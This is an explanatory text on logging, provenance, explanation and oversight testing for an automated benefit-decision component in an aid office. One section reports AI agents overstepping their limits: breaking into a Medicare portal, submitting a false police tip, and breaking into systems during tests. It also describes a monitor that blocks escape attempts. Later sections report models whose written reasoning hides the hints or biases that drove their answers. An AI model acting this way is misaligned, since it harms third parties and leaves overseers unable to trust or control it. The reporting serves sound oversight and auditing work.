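The record also needs a separate field for what actually happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a recommendation, a decision and the decision's execution. If a caseworker overrides a refusal but an overnight update restores it, the decision field still contains "grant", and the office will notice only if it compares that field with the payments. Corrections should be new, dated entries so that the original mistake stays visible.

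### Provenance graphs

The provenance of a piece of data is where it came from and who or what produced it. W3C, the organisation that develops web standards, published PROV, a common way to describe provenance, in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines the data model, and *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains it using the example of a blogger who finds a mistake in a newspaper chart and traces it to the person who compiled the data.

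PROV has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a tax record or a letter. An activity uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. The term is broader than "AI agent". Calling the component an agent in PROV doesn't make it answerable for a refusal.

Part of the woman's case looks like this in PROV's notation, without the times:

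```
used(recommend, taxRecord)
wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, recommend)
wasAssociatedWith(recommend, component)
used(secondReview, taxRecord)
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, secondReview)
wasAssociatedWith(secondReview, caseworkerB)
actedOnBehalfOf(caseworkerB, aidOffice)
```

Together, such statements form a graph that the office can search in both directions. It can trace the refusal back through the second review to the tax record, or start from outdated tax records and find every refusal that relied on one.

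The office uses the forward search to find the other families. Suppose the fault lasted twelve weeks and caused 20 extra refusals a week among people who had reported a job loss, as in the monitoring example. The office made about 3,300 refusals in that time, and rereading them all would take 1,650 hours. Searching for refusals that combine a reported job loss with last year's tax record narrows them to about 480, which would take 240 hours to reread.

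A graph's usefulness depends on the statements in it. "The second review used the file" can be true even if the caseworker skipped half of the file. PROV also lets the office choose what to record.

### Reviewing the whole process

The graph traces the refusal to last year's tax record but doesn't show why the component was built to use that record. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that records should cover the whole process around a model, from the decision to buy it to the investigation of its mistakes. They call a process with such records reviewable.

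The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the official decided properly, for example by considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the outcome was right. A court can often check this without knowing how the model works. In the woman's case, the list of inputs is enough, because her current income was relevant and the component never received it.

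Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. The entries for the aid office are examples of what its records might contain.

| Stage | Steps | In the aid office |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Minutes showing that the office chose the tax database because current payslips came only on paper |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The provider's test results, with no separate figure for newly unemployed people |
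| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The decision record and the refusal letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | The June appeal, the search for other families and what the office told them |

Here the cause appears in the minutes, from months before the first application. If the office kept only decision records, it might blame the model or the second caseworker. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead in this way.

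Some of these records belong to the provider, so the office needs a contractual right to see them. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company that treated the method as its intellectual property.

Cobbe and colleagues argue against recording everything, since too much material can hide the important parts. They say records should be accurate, proportionate to the need, and relevant and easy to understand for the people who will ask for an account. Accuracy includes recording what staff actually do, which often differs from the manual. The proposal is a framework, and they did not test whether organisations that follow it find more of their mistakes.

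### Tamper-evident logs

After a complaint, someone at the office might change "grant, page 6" to "refuse". A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before it, so people can detect such a change.

The link is a hash, a short value that a fixed calculation derives from the text. If *eₙ* is entry number *n*, *hₙ* is its hash, and ‖ means "joined to", then

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁* ‖ *eₙ*).

Each hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which takes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. It adds up the positions of the letters in the alphabet, which gives 74 for "refuse" and 60 for "grant", then adds seven times the previous hash and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0.

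| Entry | Calculation | Stored hash | After someone changes entry 2 to "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Component: refuse | 7 × 0 + 74 = 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 2. First caseworker: grant | 7 × 74 + 60 = 578 | 78 | 7 × 74 + 74 = 592, so 92 |
| 3. Second caseworker: refuse | 7 × 78 + 74 = 620 | 20 | 7 × 92 + 74 = 718, so 18 |

An auditor who recalculates the hashes finds 92 where the log has 78. Someone with full access to the log could also replace the later hashes, so the office should send the newest hash to an outside body every evening. If that body has 20 on file and the log now ends in 18, somebody has changed an entry. The toy function has only 100 possible hashes, which means many different texts share the same hash. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

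The chain protects entries only after the software has written them. If the second caseworker enters "page 2" without reading that page, the log preserves a false statement. The log also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

### Replaying a decision

An office can test a record by replaying it, which means running the stored inputs through the same version of the component again. If the output matches, the record probably contains everything that affected it. Replay covers only the component's part of the decision, and it can fail even if the record is accurate.

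By June, the tax database could contain a newer record for the woman. A replay that queries the database again would use the new income and recommend a grant, which would hide the fault. The decision record therefore has to contain the income figure itself as well as a reference to its source.

The model may also no longer be available. If the provider runs it on its own servers, the office has only a version name, and providers retire old versions. The contract should require the provider to keep each version available for as long as applicants can challenge decisions made with it. Otherwise the stored output is the only evidence of what the model recommended.

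Finally, identical runs can produce different outputs. Language models often choose each word partly at random. An office can usually turn off this randomness, but small differences may remain, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can depend on what else the server is processing. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Such a difference can change the output in a borderline case from "refuse" to "grant".

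Because the component's output can vary between runs, a single replay that differs from the record doesn't prove tampering. A matching replay doesn't prove that the output was stable, either. If the component recommends a grant in one run out of ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 replays all result in "refuse", and a 4% chance that 30 do.

### Traces of AI agents

If the office uses agents to collect documents and prepare letters, one refusal may involve dozens of actions by several programs. A trace links these actions by giving each one a number and a reference to the action that led to it.

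| Entry | Led to by | Who acted | Action | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Second caseworker | Orders a refusal letter | Decide cases |
| 2 | 1 | Letter agent | Requests the grounds from the document agent | Contact other agents |
| 3 | 2 | Document agent | Reads the tax record | Read tax data |
| 4 | 2 | Document agent | Tries to open bank statements, without success | None |
| 5 | 2 | Document agent | Returns "income above limit" | Reply to agents |
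| 6 | 5 | Letter agent | Drafts the letter | Edit drafts |
| 7 | 6 | Second caseworker | Approves the letter | Send letters |

If each agent kept only its own log, the office could trace the letter to the letter agent but not to the tax record. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want one entry for every handoff between agents, as part of a "decision–action lineage" that runs from the source data through the decision and the action to the effects. They describe the term as their own working vocabulary, so suppliers might not use it.

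Each agent needs its own identity. If the document agent used the caseworker's login, the trace would wrongly show that she had read the tax record. The trace should also store the permissions that applied at the time, because an administrator may change them later. It should include failed attempts such as entry 4, since an agent that keeps trying to open bank statements may soon find another way. The software that connects the agents to their tools should write the trace, and the agents should be unable to edit it.

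### Having a log and reading it

In 2026, two AI companies found harmful actions by their own agents weeks or months after they happened, even though records existed.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

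| Period | Length | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June until OpenAI's security team documented the breach, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | In OpenAI's logs |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September | At least 29 days | With OpenAI's security team |
| Until the agency saw the email on 11 September | 35.5 hours | In an inbox that staff checked once a day |
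| Until the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September | 4 days | With its cybersecurity staff |

OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of agent runs. The logs were detailed enough for it to tell the agency which files the agent had read, that it had created a small test file, and that there was no sign of access to patient records. This is a fairly good result for traceability, but the logs were useless for monitoring and control until somebody read them. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and wrote that it should have handled its response better.

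Both Anthropic and the Philadelphia police had a record of a false tip that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted on 18 July. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The spam filter prevented a wasted investigation, but it also meant that nobody asked where the tip had come from.

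Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world impact so far. One of them is submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

Logs are hard to review when there are millions of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. A person spending one minute on each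 of those would have needed about 153,000 hours. The wider search found nothing else as serious, though it relied on Anthropic's own model to judge the transcripts.

Anthropic has since added a monitor that works while its models are running. When an action looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, the monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

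The aid office has only about 500 new records a week. A program can check every refusal each night for known faults, such as an outdated tax record. The analyst can read 20 records a week in full to look for faults nobody has thought of. The office also needs a list of every system that keeps a log, including the payment and mailing software, so that searches don't miss any. Reports from outside should go to whoever is on duty and trigger the same alert as a jump in refusals.

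### What the law requires

Three articles of the AI Act cover logs, and they apply to the aid office from 2 December 2027, like the other high-risk duties. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer for the logs it controls.

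Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for an aid office, so a log of times, inputs and outputs could comply and still leave out what the caseworkers saw and why they made their decisions.

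The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to read the logs regularly either. Article 26(5) comes closest, since it requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks and serious incidents. A provider can make this duty more concrete by including a weekly check of the logs in the instructions.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when logs kept for only six months would already have been deleted. The woman's June appeal falls within the six months, but a court case the following year would not.

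The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, may fill some of these gaps. AESIA's guide still listed it as a draft in December 2025. ISO and IEC have drafted a separate international standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Auditors can already use *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that treats auditability as a risk area of its own. Until the European standard is final, the six questions are a reasonable minimum.

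### How much to keep, and for how long

Storage is a small problem for an office of this size. At 20 kilobytes each, a month's 2,000 records take up 40 megabytes. Pictures of every page in the 1,257 reviews would add about 3.4 gigabytes, and a video of all 650 review hours perhaps 325 gigabytes. A year of video would fit on one large hard disk, but nobody would have time to watch it, and staff would be filmed all day. The office can instead store the data and the version of the screen layout, and rebuild the screen when somebody needs to see it.

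Data protection is a stronger reason to keep less. The records contain people's income, family circumstances and job losses, and the GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose of holding it requires. The record can refer to the dismissal letter instead of copying it, provided the office keeps the letter as long as the record. It is sensible to keep records until the appeal period and any court case have ended, and for at least six months. After that, the office can keep monthly totals without names, which are enough to detect drift.

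Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, so the usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain and put only a hash of it inside. The software adds a long random number to the data before calculating the hash. Without this number, anyone could calculate the hashes of "grant" and "refuse" and see which one matches. Until the time limit expires, the office should treat the hash as personal data too. The office then deletes the data and the random number. The chain stays intact, and the remaining hash reveals nothing about the woman.

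A list of the pages caseworkers opened can protect them from unfair blame, but a manager could also use it to rank them by speed. Caseworkers would then soon learn to click through all nine pages, and the list would no longer show what they had read. Cobbe and colleagues recommend access controls and a log of who has looked at the records. The aid office could also replace caseworkers' names with codes, leave the key to the codes with the legal officer, and allow its use only for an appeal, a complaint or a suspected fault. For monitoring, the analyst needs to know how often caseworkers miss page six, but not which of them missed it.

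## Explaining why the system decided as it did

The legal officer can use the woman's decision record to reconstruct the events of 12 March almost minute by minute and still not know why the component recommended refusal. The record shows an income of €29,400, a reported job loss and the on-screen reason "income above limit", but the provider may have programmed the screen to show those words for every refused applicant with an income above €24,000. The component might also have learned from old files that the office often refused people who had just lost a job, perhaps because their papers were incomplete.

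### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why the component refused may want to know which inputs changed the output, what computation produced it, or whether the decision was justified. The office can find out which inputs mattered by changing them and running the component again. Understanding the computation requires reading the model or analysing its internals. Whether the refusal was justified depends on the benefit rules and the woman's circumstances, which nobody can learn by studying the component.

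If the recorded income did change the output, "income above limit" is a true explanation, but the refusal is still wrong because the rules count current income, not the recorded figure. A component could also refuse an ineligible applicant for the wrong reason, such as their postcode, and caseworkers who check only the result would not notice until it refused an eligible applicant with the same postcode.

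### A model that people can read

Some models are simple enough to explain themselves. Suppose the component were a scoring model that recommends refusal at four points or more:

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Income above the limit | 6 |
| Savings above €10,000 | 6 |
| Rent above half of income | −2 |

The woman has no savings and pays a high rent, so she gets 6 − 2 = 4 points and is refused. The table shows the whole computation. It has no line for a recent job loss, so a careful reader could see before the first application that the model scores newly unemployed people as if they were still earning.

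The table doesn't show why income counts for six points rather than five, or whether the recorded income is current. It is also readable only because it is short. If it had 300 lines, a caseworker could still add up the points but would struggle to see what the model does overall.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution is a method for models that nobody can read. It gives each input a share of the output. Suppose the component is such a model, calculates a refusal score from 0 to 100, and recommends refusal from 50. The office compares the woman with a typical applicant who has an income of €20,000 and reports no job loss, and runs all four combinations:

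| Income | Job loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | Not reported | 20 |
| €29,400 | Not reported | 60 |
| €20,000 | Reported | 30 |
| €29,400 | Reported | 90 |

Her score is 70 points above the typical applicant's. The job loss adds 10 points at the lower income but 30 at the higher one, so its share depends on which input the office changes first. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, average over every order. For input *i* out of *n* inputs,

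*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when those inputs have the woman's values and the rest have the typical applicant's. With two inputs, both weights are ½:

- **Income:** ½ × (60 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 50
- **Job loss:** ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 60) = 20

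The shares add up to 70, but they depend on whom she is compared with. If she is compared with a typical applicant who has also lost a job, income gets 60 points and the job loss gets none. The shares also don't show what would have changed the result. The job loss contributed 20 points, yet without it her score would have been 60 and the component would still have recommended refusal. Calculating exact values for n inputs takes 2ⁿ runs, which is over a million for 20 inputs, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

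### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change, usually the smallest, that would have led to a different output. Suppose further runs show that the woman's result changes at €24,000. The explanation given to her would be "with €5,400 less recorded income, the component would have recommended a grant". For an applicant with €24,200, it would be "with 200 euros less income, aid would have been granted".

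This form of explanation is useful to the woman because she can reply that her income has fallen by more than that. But it does not show her how the component calculates, and there may be several such changes, some of which she cannot make.

An explanation can also mislead if more than one reason applies. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family whose application for US public housing fails because their assets are above the limit. They also own a suitable home, which would disqualify them on its own. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again.

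Arunkumar had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, some for benefits and some for access to computer systems, and calculated whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the result. When a refusal has several reasons, giving one correct reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. In six of the seven sets of rules, this was almost never true. On refusals that mostly had several reasons, the strongest commercial models gave a usable explanation 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. All 14 open models that had scored below 90% improved when told to name every rule. The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the rates do not measure how often real applicants get useless advice.

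### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The usual tests change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. These tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

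Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two tests for explanations that pick out certain inputs. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the model keeps only the cited inputs, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those inputs are removed, and a large fall is good. Suppose an applicant has both too much income and too much savings, and either alone produces a score of 90. An explanation that cites only income passes the sufficiency test, because the score stays at 90 without the savings. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because the score also stays at 90 without the income.

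Infidelity is a test for attributions. It compares the predicted change in the score with the actual one, squares the difference and averages the results. Here are the Shapley values for the woman next to a rival attribution that gives income 60 points and the job loss 30:

| Input set to the typical value | Actual fall | Shapley values predict | Rival predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 50 | 60 |
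| Job loss | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 70 | 70 | 90 |

Over all three changes, the average squared error is 67 for the Shapley values and 133 for the rival. If the office tests only single changes, the average is 100 for the Shapley values and zero for the rival.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses a test must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state their "principal reasons" for refusing credit. For the aid office's letters, comprehensiveness matters more than sufficiency, because an applicant needs to know what would have changed the result.

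### What a language model writes about its own reasoning

If the component is a language model, it can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text may leave out information the model used, even though it looks like a record of the computation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts a chain of thought as faithful only if it determines the answer, contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and is actually used by the model.

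In the most common test, researchers add a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B", select the cases in which the model switches to B, and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method and developer predicted its rate better than its size did.

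A keyword count in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An office that stores only the answer would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Hints in multiple-choice tests are also unlike anything in an aid application.

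In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions closer to the office's. They gave seven models pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about religion. They looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but were cited in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other. Two other models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

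The models date from 2025, and some of the altered versions may have differed in more than the intended way. But the aid office can apply the method to its own component without using review hours. It could run 2,000 stored applications through the component, each in a formal and an informal version. If 100 get a grant only in the formal version and 26 only in the informal one, the component favours formal writing by 74 in 2,000, or 3.7 percentage points. If writing style had no effect, the two counts would usually differ by less than about 22.

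*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also mentions models that keep writing long after they have reached an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews studies in which the written reasoning of models trained to reason was more faithful than that of other models, though far from perfect. Refusing an application because one number is larger than another takes almost no reasoning, so the office has little reason to trust what the model writes about its decision.

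It can still use the text as a lead. If the reasoning mentions the woman's postcode, somebody should investigate, but the postcode may have mattered even if it isn't mentioned. *Position* (2026) describes a direct check: changing the factors given as decisive in the reasoning and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the component still refuses the woman when her income is changed to €23,000, "income above limit" was not the whole reason.

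### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, a correct method that it had not used. The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

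Internal analysis has been more useful for testing a specific suspicion. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found internal patterns that represented race and gender in several models. Removing these patterns during hiring decisions reduced the bias, usually to below one percentage point, which is good evidence that the patterns had helped cause it. The aid office could not do this analysis itself if the provider runs the model and keeps its weights secret. It could require the provider to do the analysis for a named factor, but it could not yet expect a complete explanation of one refusal.

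### What explanations do to overseers

The EDPS recommends that systems give their operators a confidence score and a clear rationale, and Gaube and colleagues write that effective oversight may require explainability. Experiments only partially support this. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Machine-learning recommendations did not measurably improve the clinicians' choices, and wrong recommendations with a brief, easily understood explanation made their choices worse than when they decided alone.

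Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that explanations made no measurable difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 dermatology study of CORA, citations that seemed supportive also led physicians to give up correct answers.

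In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, but only when checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. They didn't reduce it on easy mazes, because people could easily find the exit themselves.

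Explanations therefore help mainly when they make checking a decision less work than redoing the task. A display with "income 50, job loss 20" doesn't do this, because the caseworker would have to read the whole file to find out whether the component should have weighed the inputs that way. If the display instead reads "Income €29,400, from last year's tax record; job loss reported in February", she can see in a minute that the income may be out of date and check the dismissal letter.

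A quick check could be especially useful for the 900 grants, most of which go out unread. Spending one minute on each would take 15 hours. In the same time, a caseworker could fully review 30 random grants and would find one or two wrong ones. The quick check is the better use of the time if it reveals at least two of the 45 wrong grants and leads to few false overrides. But it reveals only errors that the explanation makes visible, so the office still needs its random sample.

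The question caseworkers must answer about an explanation may also matter. When Arunkumar asked language models whether an explanation's stated reasons were correct, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations, including many that an applicant could have acted on and still been refused. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. Arunkumar did not test human judges, but it would be easy to try asking caseworkers, "Would this refusal disappear if the income were lower?"

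### What an applicant can demand

EU law gives the woman two possible routes to an explanation. The older one is Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The assessment company told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit.

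The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment on BAILII, a legal database. The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual could be enough, which would tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

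A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Like Article 22, this right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the aid office could argue that it doesn't apply because caseworkers decide. Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap because it applies to decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems, including the office's component. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the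 person can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 doesn't expressly require the office to explain how the component reached its output. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which would usually require more than "a program recommended refusal". According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article is likely to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

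It is also unclear whether Article 86 already applies to the office. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The Act became generally applicable on that day, but the July amendment postponed the high-risk classification rules until December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An applicant could argue that the right exists now, and the office could reply that it has no high-risk system yet.

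The office can avoid the dispute by giving the woman the information she needs in its first letter. It would tell her that a program compared the €29,400 in last year's tax record with the €24,000 limit and recommended refusal, and that a caseworker then made the decision. It would also list anything else that would bar her, and ask for proof if her income has since fallen to €24,000 or less. She could then have sent the dismissal letter again in March instead of appealing in June.

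### Should high-stakes decisions be limited to readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a US computer scientist, argued for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation of an unreadable model is an approximation that must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be identical to it. Rudin also disputed that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns. Choosing a model that nobody can inspect is hard to defend when a readable one is equally accurate.

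The argument against using a readable component is strongest when it is less accurate than the alternative. If its error rate were 6% instead of 5%, it would make 20 more wrong recommendations a month, and some families would lose aid as a result. To offset this, caseworkers would have to catch 20 more errors a month because they could read the model.

Readable models may not help people notice a system's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues showed people a model that estimated apartment prices. Those who could see how it worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had more information to deal with. A readable model may therefore help an analyst who has a week to study it more than a caseworker who sees it for a minute. The outdated tax record is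 also weak evidence for readable models, because a list of inputs is enough to reveal that fault.

A ban on models that people can't interpret would also exclude the language models that can read a dismissal letter. The office can instead separate reading from deciding. A language model finds the current income in the documents and cites the page, and a short set of written rules compares that income with the limit. In Faithful CoT, a similar method that Young describes, a language model translates a question into code, which a computer then runs. Because the answer comes from running the code, the code shows how it was calculated, but the model may still have translated the question wrongly.

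This division suits the aid office because its eligibility rules are already written down, so the provider of an unreadable component for eligibility decisions should have to show that it makes fewer errors than this division does, including among the newly unemployed. The caseworker can check the cited page in a minute, but if the model overlooks page six and cites the tax record on page two, the system will correctly apply the rules to the wrong income and produce a refusal. The division suits hiring much less, since nobody has written rules for who will do a job well.

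## Testing whether the objectives are met

The aid office can now show an auditor a redesigned review, a practice schedule, decision records and letters that give reasons, but these don't prove that its caseworkers would notice the next outdated tax record. To find out, somebody has to give the caseworkers cases with known answers and count how many they get right.

### What a checklist can and can't show

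Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor turns the article into items to tick, such as whether overseers know about their tendency to trust AI too much, have had adequate training, and have a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time, and researchers measure whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

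An office whose caseworkers approve forty refusals an hour could tick all three items. These caseworkers have heard the warning, taken the course and seen the button. Adding items doesn't solve this, because the list could grow endlessly to include details such as the skills each overseer needs and the maximum length of a shift.

| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | A control, a rule or a course exists | People catch errors under the tested conditions |
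| What it can miss | Nobody uses the control, or it doesn't help | Conditions outside the test, such as a busy week |
| Main cost | An auditor's time | Staff time, prepared cases and somebody who can design and analyse a study |
| Use elsewhere | Easy to repeat in another office | Another office may get a different result |

In the Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues require an organisation to set objectives for each risk, turn them into criteria, describe its measures and explain why those measures are enough. But for human supervision, they mostly ask for documents, such as a description of how users can recognise errors. They leave out the loss of professional skills, which they consider a higher-level issue. The aid office could therefore satisfy the catalogue without anyone measuring whether its caseworkers can still decide a case alone.

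Overseers' performance needs to be tested because their own assessment of it can be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden faults, partly because their checks were too general to reveal them. Published experiments can't replace this testing. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work.

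Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. That condition is too narrow, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result, as it does for the office with forty refusals an hour. A checklist is still a good place to start, since an auditor can find a missing stop button in minutes. The office should then empirically test whatever passes the checklist and could cause serious harm if it failed.

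### Turning the objectives into criteria

An acceptance criterion needs a measure, a threshold and a date for the next test. The aid office could use these:

| Objective | Measure | Threshold | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control | Time from a simulated jump in refusals to a complete halt | Under four hours, with no letters sent, in every drill | In three months |
| Judgement with the component | Planted wrong refusals that the review corrects | 45 of 50 | In a year, or before a new version goes live |
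| Judgement without it | Right decisions in a year's unaided cases | 92% | In a year |
| Traceability | Past decisions that an outsider can reconstruct | 20 of 20 | In a year, or after a change to the records |

The office has to choose its thresholds and justify them by the harm at stake. About 55 of its refusals each month start as wrong recommendations. A review that corrects 80% of them leaves 11 families a month without aid they are entitled to, and one that corrects 90% leaves five or six. The head of the office can't determine from statistics which number is acceptable, so she should write down her reason next to the threshold, for example that a wrong refusal can lead to an eviction nobody can reverse. She can defend a lower threshold for wrong grants, which mostly cost money.

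She also has to set the thresholds before the test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can afterwards describe whatever it did as the best possible option.

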